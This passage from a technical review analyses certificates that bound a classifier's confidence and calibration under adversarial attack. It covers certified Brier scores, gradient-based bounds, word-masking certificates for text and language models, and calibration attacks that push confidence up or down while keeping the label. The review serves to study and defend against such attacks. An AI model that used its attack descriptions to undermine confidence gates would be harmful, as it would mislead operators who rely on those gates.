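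An exact solution is still possible when there are few bins. The absolute value of a sum is the larger of the sum and its negative, so one can give each bin a plus or minus sign and add up the signed sums. Once the signs are fixed, the answers no longer affect one another, and each takes the bin and confidence that add most to the total. The largest total over all patterns of signs, divided by $N$, is the exact maximum. Two bins have four patterns, and the best one for the example has a minus for the lower bin and a plus for the upper bin. It gives 0.425, a limit that the attacker approaches as the wrong answer's confidence rises toward 0.5. Emde and colleagues timed their method with 15 bins, which have 32,768 patterns. Checking them all for 7,000 answers takes about 3.4 billion elementary steps, a small job for a graphics processor.

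Emde and colleagues instead used an approximate solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It lets the assignments take values between 0 and 1, improves the assignments and the confidences in turn, and raises a penalty until the assignments return to 0 or 1. ADMM provably converges on convex problems, where every local maximum is also the overall maximum, but this problem is not convex. Emde and colleagues call the result the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE). The solver took less than two minutes for 7,000 answers and 15 bins.

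ADMM was compared with two alternatives. One takes the confidences that maximise the Brier score and calculates their ECE. The other does gradient ascent on a smooth approximation of the ECE. ADMM found errors up to about 0.2 larger than the smooth approximation did. In 17 of 19 cases, ADMM with a single group of settings did at least as well as the best of 2,000 runs of the smooth approximation.

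### Is the approximate error a certificate?

A certificate has to be at least as large as the worst-case error. ADMM returns confidences and bins that satisfy all the conditions, so the intervals do allow an error as large as the ACCE, but they may also allow a larger one that the solver missed. The error the solver finds depends on its settings. When Emde and colleagues compared trained models, they ran ADMM 16 times on each with different settings and kept the largest error, which suggests that a single run can miss a larger error.

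A separate error works in the opposite direction, because the program allows an attacker to move every confidence to any point in its interval, and an actual network may not. Emde and colleagues assume that the intervals are tight in their proof that the program gives the certified calibration error. The ACCE can therefore be above or below what an attacker could achieve against the network, and the method does not show which.

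The certified Brier score gives a proven upper bound on the ECE. Gaps between confidence and correctness can offset each other in the ECE, which can only lower it, so the ECE is at most the average size of these gaps. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika et al., 2026) uses this inequality to study how calibration changes during training. The Brier score is the average squared gap, so its square root is at least the average gap size. No attack within the radius can therefore raise the ECE above the square root of the certified Brier score, as long as the sampled intervals hold. In the example, this bound is 0.53 and the true maximum is 0.425.

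The table applies this ceiling to results that Emde and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 models. Salman and colleagues had trained these models on attacked images to improve their label certificates. For each radius, the table shows the model with the lowest ACCE among those whose certified accuracy is close to the best.

| Radius | ACCE found by the solver | Certified Brier score | Ceiling on the ECE |
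|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.295 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.290 | 0.538 |
| 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.363 | 0.602 |

At radii of 0.50 and 1.00, the solver's result can be at most 0.045 and 0.038 below the exact maximum, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes. At 0.05, it can be up to 0.186 below. Much of that difference probably arises because the ceiling ignores how gaps within bins offset each other, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much. An operator who needs a guarantee should use the ceiling or calculate the exact maximum, and treat the ACCE as an estimate.

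Even the exact maximum would apply only to the test set. Emde and colleagues note that their method bounds the estimated ECE, which can differ from the model's true calibration error on new inputs. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) bounds the true calibration error of a binary classifier. The operator adds a small random change to each output probability, which makes the relation between confidence and accuracy smooth enough to estimate reliably, with almost no loss of performance. That bound does not account for attacks, and nobody appears to have combined the two methods.

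### The bounds on image classifiers

Emde and colleagues calculated certified Brier scores for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At a radius of 0.25, the score roughly doubled for models with little noise and rose by less than half for models with more noise, although the models with more noise started with worse scores.

Among the adversarially trained ImageNet models that they examined, the one below can certify the largest radii. It uses noise with $\sigma$ = 1.00.

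| Radius | Certified accuracy | Certified Brier score | ACCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42.8% | 0.197 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 | 38.6% | 0.228 | 0.325 |
| 1.00 | 35.8% | 0.271 | 0.380 |
| 2.00 | 28.8% | 0.403 | 0.568 |
| 3.00 | 21.8% | 0.663 | 0.809 |

A radius of 3.00 is about the size of the attack that raised an undefended ImageNet classifier's calibration error to 47%. At that radius, the solver found an error of 0.81 within the certified intervals, so the certificate does not rule out an almost complete loss of calibration and is useful only for much smaller attacks.

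The certified Brier score also limits how many wrong answers can pass a confidence gate. A wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.8 adds at least 0.64 to the sum, so the share of such answers cannot exceed the certified Brier score divided by 0.64. For the CIFAR-10 model with a score of 0.087 at a radius of 0.05, this share is at most 13.6% of the certified answers. An operator who has the individual intervals can get a tighter limit by counting the wrong answers whose upper bound reaches 0.8.

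The models with the best certified accuracy at large radii tend to have the worst certified calibration. A large radius requires a wide margin between the top label and the runner-up, and Emde and colleagues suggest that such margins make a model overconfident. At small radii, better accuracy and better calibration go together.

### Adversarial calibration training

Adversarial training changes each training image in the way that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly. Salman and colleagues adapted it to smoothed classifiers. Emde and colleagues keep the training step but choose the change that most harms calibration, which they call adversarial calibration training (ACT). One version, Brier-ACT, looks for the change that maximises the Brier score, while another, ACCE-ACT, maximises the calibration error by alternating between updating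 the images and updating the assignment of answers to bins. Because calibration is a property of a group of answers, ACCE-ACT uses batches of 2,048 images instead of 256. Creating its attacks took only 3.4% longer than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Emde and colleagues trained existing models for 10 more epochs (passes through the training data). To check whether any benefit came from the extra training alone, they also gave the models 10 more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The table shows each method's best score on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) among models whose certified accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the highest.

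| Measure and radius | Original models | Extra ordinary training | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCE, 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| ACCE, 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| ACCE, 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| ACCE, 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.471 |
| Certified Brier, 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| Certified Brier, 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
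| Certified Brier, 0.50 | 0.289 | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| Certified Brier, 1.00 | 0.363 | 0.319 | 0.325 | 0.249 |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.50 comes from the extra training. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the ACCE by 0.066, and using calibration attacks lowers it by at most another 0.014. At a radius of 1.00, ACCE-ACT lowers the ACCE by 0.093, and ordinary adversarial training achieves about half of that reduction.

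A model trained against the ADMM solver might become harder for the solver to analyse, which would lower the ACCE without lowering the worst case. The certified Brier score does not depend on the solver, and at a radius of 1.00 ACCE-ACT lowers it to 0.249, compared with 0.319 after additional standard training, so the improvement at that radius is real. The ACCE there is still 0.471, so an attacker may be able to make confidence and accuracy differ by almost half the scale on average.

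ACCE-ACT also lowered the ACCE at a radius of 1.00 on three other small-image datasets, from 0.480 to 0.438 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from 0.602 to 0.497 on SVHN (house numbers) and from 0.605 to 0.531 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it fell only from 0.661 to 0.650. These comparisons do not include a model given the extra ordinary training, so part of each improvement may come from additional training, as on CIFAR-10. The tests on the three small-image datasets used only 500 images each.

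### CalCErt and the slope of the confidence

Fillioux and colleagues wanted a method for an already trained medical image classifier that will be used as is, without smoothing. For each image, *CalCErt* needs the model's confidence and one gradient, which measures how fast the confidence changes as the image changes.

The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If a model's confidence changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an attack of size $R$ can move it by at most $LR$. Fillioux and colleagues estimate a separate constant for each image as the length of the gradient at that image.

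They bound the miscalibration of each confidence bin, which is the gap between the bin's accuracy and its mean confidence. An attack could push a confidence across the edge of a bin, so they shrink bin $k$ at both ends by at least $L_kR$, where $L_k$ is the largest estimated constant among the images in the shrunken bin. Their bound applies only to images inside the shrunken bin:

$$\text{miscalibration under attack}\;\le\;\bigl|\hat A_k-\hat P_k\bigr|+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR$$

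The first term is the gap between accuracy $\hat A_k$ and mean confidence $\hat P_k$ on clean images. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over $m_k$ independent images is likely to be from its true value. Fillioux and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so this bound holds with 95% probability. The third term is the possible change in confidence.

Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 images, with an accuracy of 0.82 and a mean confidence of 0.85. If the estimated constant is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, the three terms are 0.03, 0.136 and 0.02, which add up to a bound of 0.186. The shrunken bin runs from 0.82 to 0.88. With only 20 images, the second term would be 0.30. With an estimated constant of 0.5, the shrunken bin would contain only the value 0.85, and almost no image would qualify.

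### Why a gradient does not prove the bound

The third term is a guarantee only if $L_k$ bounds the slope of the confidence everywhere within the radius. The gradient gives the slope only at the clean image, and the slope can be much larger nearby. Fillioux and colleagues describe their constant as a first-order approximation, and the following example shows how badly it can fail.

Many binary classifiers compute the confidence $g$ from a score $h$, the log-odds, as $g=1/(1+e^{-h})$. The slope of the confidence is $g(1-g)$ times the slope of the score, and $g(1-g)$ is 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999 and 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5. The gradient of the confidence is therefore close to zero for a very confident answer, and it grows as soon as an attack begins to lower the confidence.

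Suppose the confidence is 0.999 and the score falls steadily at a rate of 60 per unit of distance. The gradient of the confidence at the clean image is 0.06, so for a radius of 0.1 the method predicts a drop of no more than 0.006, to 0.993. The score actually falls from 6.9 to 0.9, which lowers the confidence to 0.71. The label stays the same, but the answer now fails a gate with a confidence threshold of 0.8. Even for this very simple classifier, the method underestimates the drop by a factor of almost 50.

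A similar dispute arose in 2018 over CLEVER, a score that estimates how large an attack must be to change a label. CLEVER samples gradients at many points around an input and uses statistics to extrapolate to the steepest slope. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the score can be too high when a network's gradients are masked, for instance because the network is flat almost everywhere. Goodfellow argued that a security guarantee needs a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, which CLEVER does not provide. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reports that an improved version handles his staircase-shaped example. The improved score is still an estimate. The method of Fillioux and colleagues uses only one gradient per image, so it is less protected against this failure than CLEVER is.

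A proof would need an upper limit on the slope throughout the radius. Such a limit is particularly hard to find for transformers, the type of network used in language models and in the vision transformers that Fillioux and colleagues mainly tested. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore classes the standard attention layer as not globally Lipschitz. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on their slope, no one has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) does derive a limit for a single attention layer near a given input, and reports that it is tighter than earlier limits on a large vision transformer.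 A certificate for confidence would have to combine such limits across all the network's layers and over the whole radius.

The second term of the bound also has a gap. It is meant to cover the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds only sampling error, not how many labels an attack can change. With a valid Lipschitz constant, this gap would matter only for low-confidence bins, because a label with more than half of the probability is always the top label. With an estimated constant, labels can change in any bin. Emde and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the labels first.

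### Tests on medical images

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets from MedMNIST, a standard collection of medical images that includes blood cells, tissue samples and X-rays. They used three sizes of vision transformer and one convolutional network. The radius of 0.1 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

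The bounds were calculated on one set of images and checked on another, after random noise was added or one of four standard attacks was applied. Coverage is the share of bins in which the measured miscalibration stayed within the bound. The table shows the results for the eight datasets whose test images resemble those used to calculate the bounds.

| Model | Coverage, random noise | Coverage, four attacks | Average distance between bound and measured value |
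|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| Middle-sized vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Convolutional network (ResNet-18) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 to 0.59 |

If the bounds were valid with 95% probability, no attack within the radius should lower coverage much below 0.95. For the transformers, three of the four attacks lowered it to about 0.90. Some of these violations may come from chance variation in small test bins. Fillioux and colleagues also replaced the separate sampling terms with one shared value because some bins held too few images. The shared value makes the bound too small for those bins.

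The bounds are also loose. Miscalibration lies between 0 and 1, and the bounds differed from the measured values by 0.3 to 0.6 on average. High coverage is informative only if the bounds are close to the measured values, since a bound of 1 for every bin would have perfect coverage. Most of these bounds are too loose for a clinic to act on.

Two simpler methods had coverage between 0.33 and 0.48 on the same datasets. One measures miscalibration on images with random noise and uses the result as the bound, and the other does the same with images altered by the attack. Neither adds a safety margin, so one would expect the measured value to exceed the bound in about half of the bins. The comparison shows that adding a margin helps, but not that the gradient is a good way to choose it. Testing the bound without the gradient term would have separated the two effects.

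Coverage was lower on the other three datasets, where the test images differ from the images used to calculate the bounds. For the convolutional network, it was 0.57 with random noise and between 0.23 and 0.50 under attack. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that both sets of images come from the same source, so the bound is not justified for these datasets. This is a serious limit in practice because hospitals often change their scanners and their mix of patients.

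The attacks in these tests were designed to change the label, not to disturb calibration. An adaptive attacker would look for images with high confidence, a flat gradient and a steep drop nearby, as in the two-label classifier example. Fillioux and colleagues did not test such an attack. They call their work an exploratory first step, and their bound is best read as an estimate of the damage that ordinary small changes can do.

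### What a language model would need

The formula for the certified Brier score does not depend on images, so it would also apply to a language model that answers multiple-choice questions if someone could certify that the model's choice stays the same and that its confidence, measured by token probability, stays within an interval. For free-form answers, someone would have to certify that a correct answer stays correct even if its wording changes.

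The gradient method is harder to transfer because the gradient at one sentence does not bound the confidence after a word changes. Sampling-based and verbal confidence come from generated text, which has no gradient with respect to the input.

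## A certificate for text that hides words at random

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which hides most of a text's words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, so that the model rarely sees the few words an attacker has changed. RanMASK certifies the label of a text classifier. The same argument also bounds a model's confidence, but the bound is tight only if the model sees very little of the text.

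### Why Gaussian noise does not suit words

Gaussian smoothing needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but a word can't change gradually from "aspirin" to "ibuprofen". Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that this leaves no direct way to measure how far an altered text is from the original, and so no radius for a certificate. An attacker can also insert or delete words, which has no counterpart in attacks on images.

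RanMASK measures the distance between two texts of equal length as the number of positions at which they differ, so its perturbation radius $d$ is a whole number. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" differ at two positions. The attacker may put anything in the changed positions, including a misspelling or an unrelated word.

### How masking certifies a label

The method comes from image classification. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) studied attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. Its classifier labels many copies of the image, each keeping only $k$ randomly chosen pixels, and returns the most common label. RanMASK does the same with text, keeping $k$ of the $L$ words in each copy and replacing the rest with placeholders.

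Suppose the attacker has substituted two words of a 50-word text. Any copy that hides both words is identical to a copy of the original text, so it gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one of the two words can get a different label. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose which words to keep, and $\binom{L-d}{k}$ of them avoid all $d$ changed words. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

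$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{L-d}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}}$$

Levine and Feizi proved that the attack can change any label's vote share by at most $\Delta$. If the top label has a share above $0.5+\Delta$, it therefore keeps its majority after the attack.

### The same bound for an average confidence

The theorem covers vote shares, but a confidence gate might instead use the model's average score for one answer. The extension to average scores below does not come from a published paper, but it needs only one more step.

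Fix an answer, and let the model give it a score between 0 and 1 after reading each copy. Let $p$ be the average score over the copies of the original text and $p'$ the average over the copies of the attacked text. Copies that hide every changed word are the same for both texts, so they contribute the same amount $m$ to both averages. The remaining copies make up a share $\Delta$ of the total. Each of them scores between 0 and 1, so together they add between 0 and $\Delta$. Both averages therefore lie between $m$ and $m+\Delta$, and

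$$|p'-p|\le\Delta$$

A model can reach this limit. If it gives a score of 1 to every copy that shows a certain word, and a score of 0 to those copies once the attacker has replaced the word, the average drops by exactly $\Delta$.

For images, Kumar and colleagues tightened the bound by using the whole distribution of scores. That does not work here, because masked copies of the original text never contain the attacker's words, so their scores cannot be used to predict the scores of copies that do. If every masked copy scores 0.55, an attacker can still lower the average to $0.55(1-\Delta)$, whereas with Gaussian noise the average could not change.

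### The bound for a 50-word question

The table shows $\Delta$, the most that an attacker can move the average confidence, for a question of 50 words.

| Words each copy keeps | 1 word substituted | 2 words substituted | 5 words substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

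If each copy keeps five words and the attacker substitutes two, a confidence of 0.90 cannot fall below 0.71. If each copy keeps 40 words, substituting one word can lower it to 0.10.

To be sure that the unattacked confidence was at least the medical gate's threshold of 0.8, an operator must require a confidence of at least $0.8+\Delta$. With five words kept, this is 0.90 against one substitution and 0.99 against two. With ten words kept, it is 1.00 against one substitution, so practically no answer would pass. The gate is therefore usable against one substitution only if the model sees fewer than one word in five.

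A copy that keeps five of 50 words has a 10% chance of showing the attacker's word, but also only a 10% chance of showing any other particular word. Suppose the right answer depends on three words that name the patient's condition, the drug and the new symptom. With 40 words kept, about half of the copies contain all three. With five kept, only about one copy in 2,000 does, so the model has to guess on nearly every copy and will not give any answer an average confidence of 0.9.

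The bound also restricts changes in confidence that ought to happen. Replacing "with" by "without" in "a patient with kidney disease" may change which drug is right. With five words kept, the confidence in the original answer can still change by at most 0.10.

An operator can limit the masking to the words an attacker controls. If the instructions and the answer options come from the operator, they can stay visible in every copy, and $L$ counts only the words of the user's question. The trade-off still applies to the words within the question.

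### Tests on text classifiers

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) published a journal version of the RanMASK paper under the same title. They took RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in masked words, trained it further on masked texts, and certified the resulting classifiers. The tasks were sorting news items into four topics (AG News, 43 words on average) and judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative (SST2).

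The classifier could identify news topics even with most of the words masked. Its accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked, when it saw about four words. Levine and Feizi found something similar for handwritten digits, which their classifier recognised with about 97% accuracy from 45 of 784 pixels. Masking reduces accuracy more for sentiment, which often depends on one or two words. Accuracy on SST2 fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and to 49.6%, which is chance, with 90% masked. A medical question whose answer depends on a few words is more like a sentiment sentence than a news item.

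Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the news items against any change to five words, and more than half of the sentiment sentences against any change to two. Both word counts appear one too high.

After an attack, the defender can rely only on votes from copies that hide every changed word. A certificate therefore requires these copies to be more than half of all copies, even if the vote was unanimous. The last column of the table shows the largest radius that meets this condition for a news item of 43 words.

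| Share of words masked | Accuracy on AG News | Published median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |

In the first four rows, the published radius is one more than the theorem allows. The published pseudocode would explain this, because it raises the number of words by one after each successful check and returns the first number that fails. If the experiments followed it, the headline results should be four words for news and one for sentiment. *MaskPure* (2024), which uses a similar certification process, reports a median radius of one word with only 10% of the words masked. If each copy shows 90% of the words, that radius should also be one lower.

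An approximation also weakens the certificates. Zeng and colleagues prove that a label's vote share falls by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the label's share of the vote among copies that show at least one word the attacker will change. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, this bound is tighter than Levine and Feizi's. But $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by picking positions at random, found that the average was very close to the overall vote share $p$, and then used $p$ in place of $\beta$.

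The agreement holds for any classifier. Every copy keeps the same number of words, so each is equally likely to show a randomly picked position, and the average of $\beta$ over all positions equals $p$. This average does not bound $\beta$ for the positions an attacker would choose. In Zeng and colleagues' example of a sentence with neutral words and a single "love", an attacker would replace "love", and $\beta$ for that word is close to 1. For a 50-word text with five words kept and two substituted, the shortcut issues a certificate when the vote share exceeds 0.62, while the proven bound requires 0.69. A defender could instead estimate $\beta$ for every possible set of positions, but there are 50 sets for one word, 1,225 for two and about 2.1 million for five. For a confidence bound, it is simpler and safer to use $\Delta$ without $\beta$.

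### Synonyms and other kinds of edits

A defender who knows which substitutions to expect can randomly replace words with related ones, which alters the text less than hiding them. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that the attacker replaces words only with synonyms from a known table. The method makes copies of the text, replacing every word with a random choice from its set of related words. The attacker's synonym has its own set, and if the two sets overlap heavily, the copies of the original and attacked texts are nearly the same.

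Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. If the attacker changes $d$ words, a label's vote share can move by at most 1 minus the product of the $d$ smallest overlaps. With overlaps of 0.95, the limit is 0.05 for one changed word and 0.23 for five. Ye and colleagues, who call the vote share a "soft score", prove the bound in both directions and show that no tighter bound is possible from the vote shares alone. The bound also holds for average scores, by the same reasoning as for masking.

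The overlap is often complete. Ye and colleagues link each word to its synonyms, to the synonyms of those synonyms and so on, and use the whole group as the word's set if it has fewer than 100 words. If "doctor", "physician" and "medic" formed such a group, all three would have the same set, and swapping one for another would not change the smoothed confidence. This let them certify film reviews in which the attacker may change every word. With BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, they certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. An attack on an ordinary BERT classifier cut its accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

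Larger sets give more overlap but distort the text more. With a smaller network on IMDB, raising the limit on set size from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%. At 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped to 67.54% and certified accuracy to 65.13%. In a medical question, even a close neighbour of a drug's name may be the name of a different drug.

SAFER's weak point is its table of synonyms. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot know which replacements an attacker will use, since real attacks may use up to 50 synonyms for a word, generate synonyms with a language model, or misspell words. SAFER gives no guarantee against replacements outside its table, while RanMASK's guarantee covers all of these attacks up to its radius.

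In tests against actual attacks, which method did better depended on how the copies' outputs were combined. Zeng and colleagues attacked both methods on AG News with TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. With a majority vote, accuracy was 78.6% for SAFER and 51.9% for RanMASK with 90% of the words masked. When they averaged the classifier's raw scores instead, SAFER fell to 26.1% and RanMASK only to 47.3%. They explain that SAFER's copies vote almost unanimously, so a small change to the text barely moves the vote and gives TextFooler no signal about which words to change next. A confidence gate cannot rely on this effect, because it needs a graded score to tell good answers from doubtful ones, and a vote that is nearly always unanimous doesn't provide one. Raw scores also have no fixed range, so $\Delta$ does not bound their average, and an operator who wants the certificate has to average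 probabilities.

Text-CRS extends certification to other edits. Zhang and colleagues describe substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion as changes to the order of the words or to their embeddings, and choose a different kind of noise for each:

- For substitution, the noise makes closer synonyms more likely.
- For reordering, it shuffles positions uniformly.
- For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings.
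- For deletion, it sets each word's embedding to zero with a certain probability.

The reported certified accuracy averages 81.7% across three collections of news items and reviews, with an older type of network and with BERT. These certificates cover labels, but the formula of Kumar and colleagues might give a confidence bound for the insertion case, since the noise there is Gaussian. The radius would again be a distance between embeddings, not a number of words.

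### Attacks outside the masking bound

The masking bound compares texts of equal length, position by position. Zeng and colleagues say that RanMASK can in theory cover insertions if one adds a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word. The guarantee then applies to the original text with blanks added, which no honest user would have sent. They also say RanMASK cannot cover deletions, because the defender does not know which words are missing.

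Leaving the hidden words out of each copy, with no placeholders, would cover both insertions and deletions. A copy of the attacked text that shows no inserted word would then also be a possible copy of the original. For a fixed $k$, the confidence could therefore move by at most the share of copies that show an inserted word, which is $1-\binom{L}{k}/\binom{L+d}{k}$. The same argument applies to deletions with the two texts exchanged. This variant is not part of RanMASK, and its copies would not show the model where words are missing.

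The certificate would not help against a long trigger. If an attacker appends 20 words to a 50-word question and each copy keeps five words, 82% of the copies contain at least one trigger word. A confidence of 0.90 could then change to anything from 0.16 to 0.98. RanMASK keeps a fixed share of the words instead of a fixed number. With 90% of the words masked, it would keep seven of the 70 words, and 92% of the copies would contain part of the trigger.

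A paraphrase is also outside any useful radius. "Today the patient has a fever" and "The patient has a fever today" differ at all six positions. Even if the word order stays the same, rewording 20 of 50 words gives a bound of 0.93 with five words kept. The theorem does not rule out that an attacker who rewrites the whole question could move the certified confidence from one end of the scale to the other.

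### Verbal and sampling-based confidence

The derivation works for any score that lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the masked copy and the model's own random choices. For verbal confidence, the operator could fix an answer, show the model each masked copy, ask how likely that answer is to be right, and average the replies. Replies without a usable number would need a fixed value such as 0, so that every copy has a score.

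The certificate is even easier to apply to sampling-based confidence. If the model answers each masked copy once, the share of copies that produce a given answer is a vote share, so Levine and Feizi's theorem applies directly. For free-form answers, the operator needs a rule for when two replies mean the same thing. If a second model decides this, it must not see the full question, because the attacker's words in it could influence every vote.

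An operator could also take the answer from the full question and use the masked copies only for the confidence. This keeps the accuracy of the unmasked model, and the certificate still covers the confidence in that answer. But this confidence differs from those in use today because it reflects how strongly fragments of the question support the answer. The confidence that a model states after reading the full question remains unprotected. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* found that such verbal confidence was generally badly calibrated even before the attacks, and a certificate would not correct that.

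Certifying text takes fewer model calls than certifying images, but still many. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose a label and 5,000 to certify it, with a 5% chance of error for each text. Using 5,000 copies for each of the medical system's 1,000 daily questions would take five million model calls a day. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error of an average over 5,000 copies is at most 0.019 with 95% probability. With 100 copies, this bound rises to 0.136, which is more than an attacker could change the average by substituting one word when each copy keeps five words.

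It is also unclear how well a large language model would handle the copies. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, but most current language models learned to predict the next word.

### Certificates for large language models in 2025 and 2026

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no certificate that protects the confidence or calibration of a large language model against an attacker, but they were too narrow to rule one out. They did find related work. *RobustMask* (2025) hides words at random to certify models that rank texts, but its guarantee does not cover confidence. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model as robust if its distribution over outputs stays within a set distance of the original for every input within the radius, and a confidence certificate would have to prove something of this kind. The paper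 also notes that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce calibration on altered inputs.

Conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers, comes closest to a guarantee for language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to the prompt and keeps its guarantee, which holds on average over many questions. The guarantee assumes new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker who alters the questions breaks this assumption.

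Conformal prediction has adversarially robust versions for classifiers. One version combines it with randomized smoothing and loosens the threshold in proportion to the radius, as described in *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to evaluate language models that act as judges. The resulting prediction sets are often too large to be useful.

The masking bound has the same problem. Suppose an operator includes every option with an average score of at least 0.30, and a four-option question has scores of 0.45, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.13. Without an attacker, the set contains only the first option. To allow for two substituted words when the mask keeps five of 50 words, the operator has to lower the threshold by 0.19, to 0.11, and the set then contains all four options.

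## Adversarial training and recalibration against calibration attacks

The masking certificate becomes too loose to use once an attacker can change more than a few words. Developers can instead use less demanding defences that carry no guarantee. They can train the model on attacked inputs or correct its confidence after training, then measure how well it withstands known attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested such defences on image classifiers against what they call calibration attacks, which change the model's confidence but not its predicted label.

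### Four attacks that keep the label

The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the top label's probability and the runner-up's. The overconfidence attack pushes the top probability toward 1. The maximum miscalibration attack, like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of incorrect ones. The random confidence attack moves the confidence for each image up or down to a randomly chosen target. The resulting scores look less extreme but no longer distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

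In the main experiments, the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities. Obadinma and colleagues adapt Square Attack, which repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps each change that helps the attack. Their version keeps a change only if the predicted label also stays the same. It changes each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255) and makes at most 1,000 attempts per image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network (ResNet-50, accuracy 88.1%) and a vision transformer (accuracy 93.5%).

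| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, mean confidence | Transformer, ECE | Transformer, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The overconfidence attack even improved the transformer's ECE, because the transformer was underconfident to begin with. But ECE does not measure the harm to a gate that accepts answers by their confidence. When the ResNet's mean confidence is 0.996, at most 2% of its answers can have confidence below 0.8. Since 12% of its answers are wrong, at least four in five wrong answers pass a gate with a threshold of 0.8.

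Calibration attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary adversarial attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three published detectors on ResNet-50. The best one on CIFAR-100 distinguished ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but this fell to 0.902 for the underconfidence attack and 0.781 for the overconfidence attack. Averaging the outputs of the two networks did not fully protect them, as underconfidence images made to attack the transformer still raised the pair's ECE from 0.028 to 0.091.

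### Recalibration after training

Obadinma and colleagues tested each defence against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and, in the last column, on a German traffic sign dataset. The undefended figures are averages over three trained models, so a difference of a few hundredths from them means little.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE before attack | ECE after attack | ECE after attack, traffic signs |
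|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.396 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
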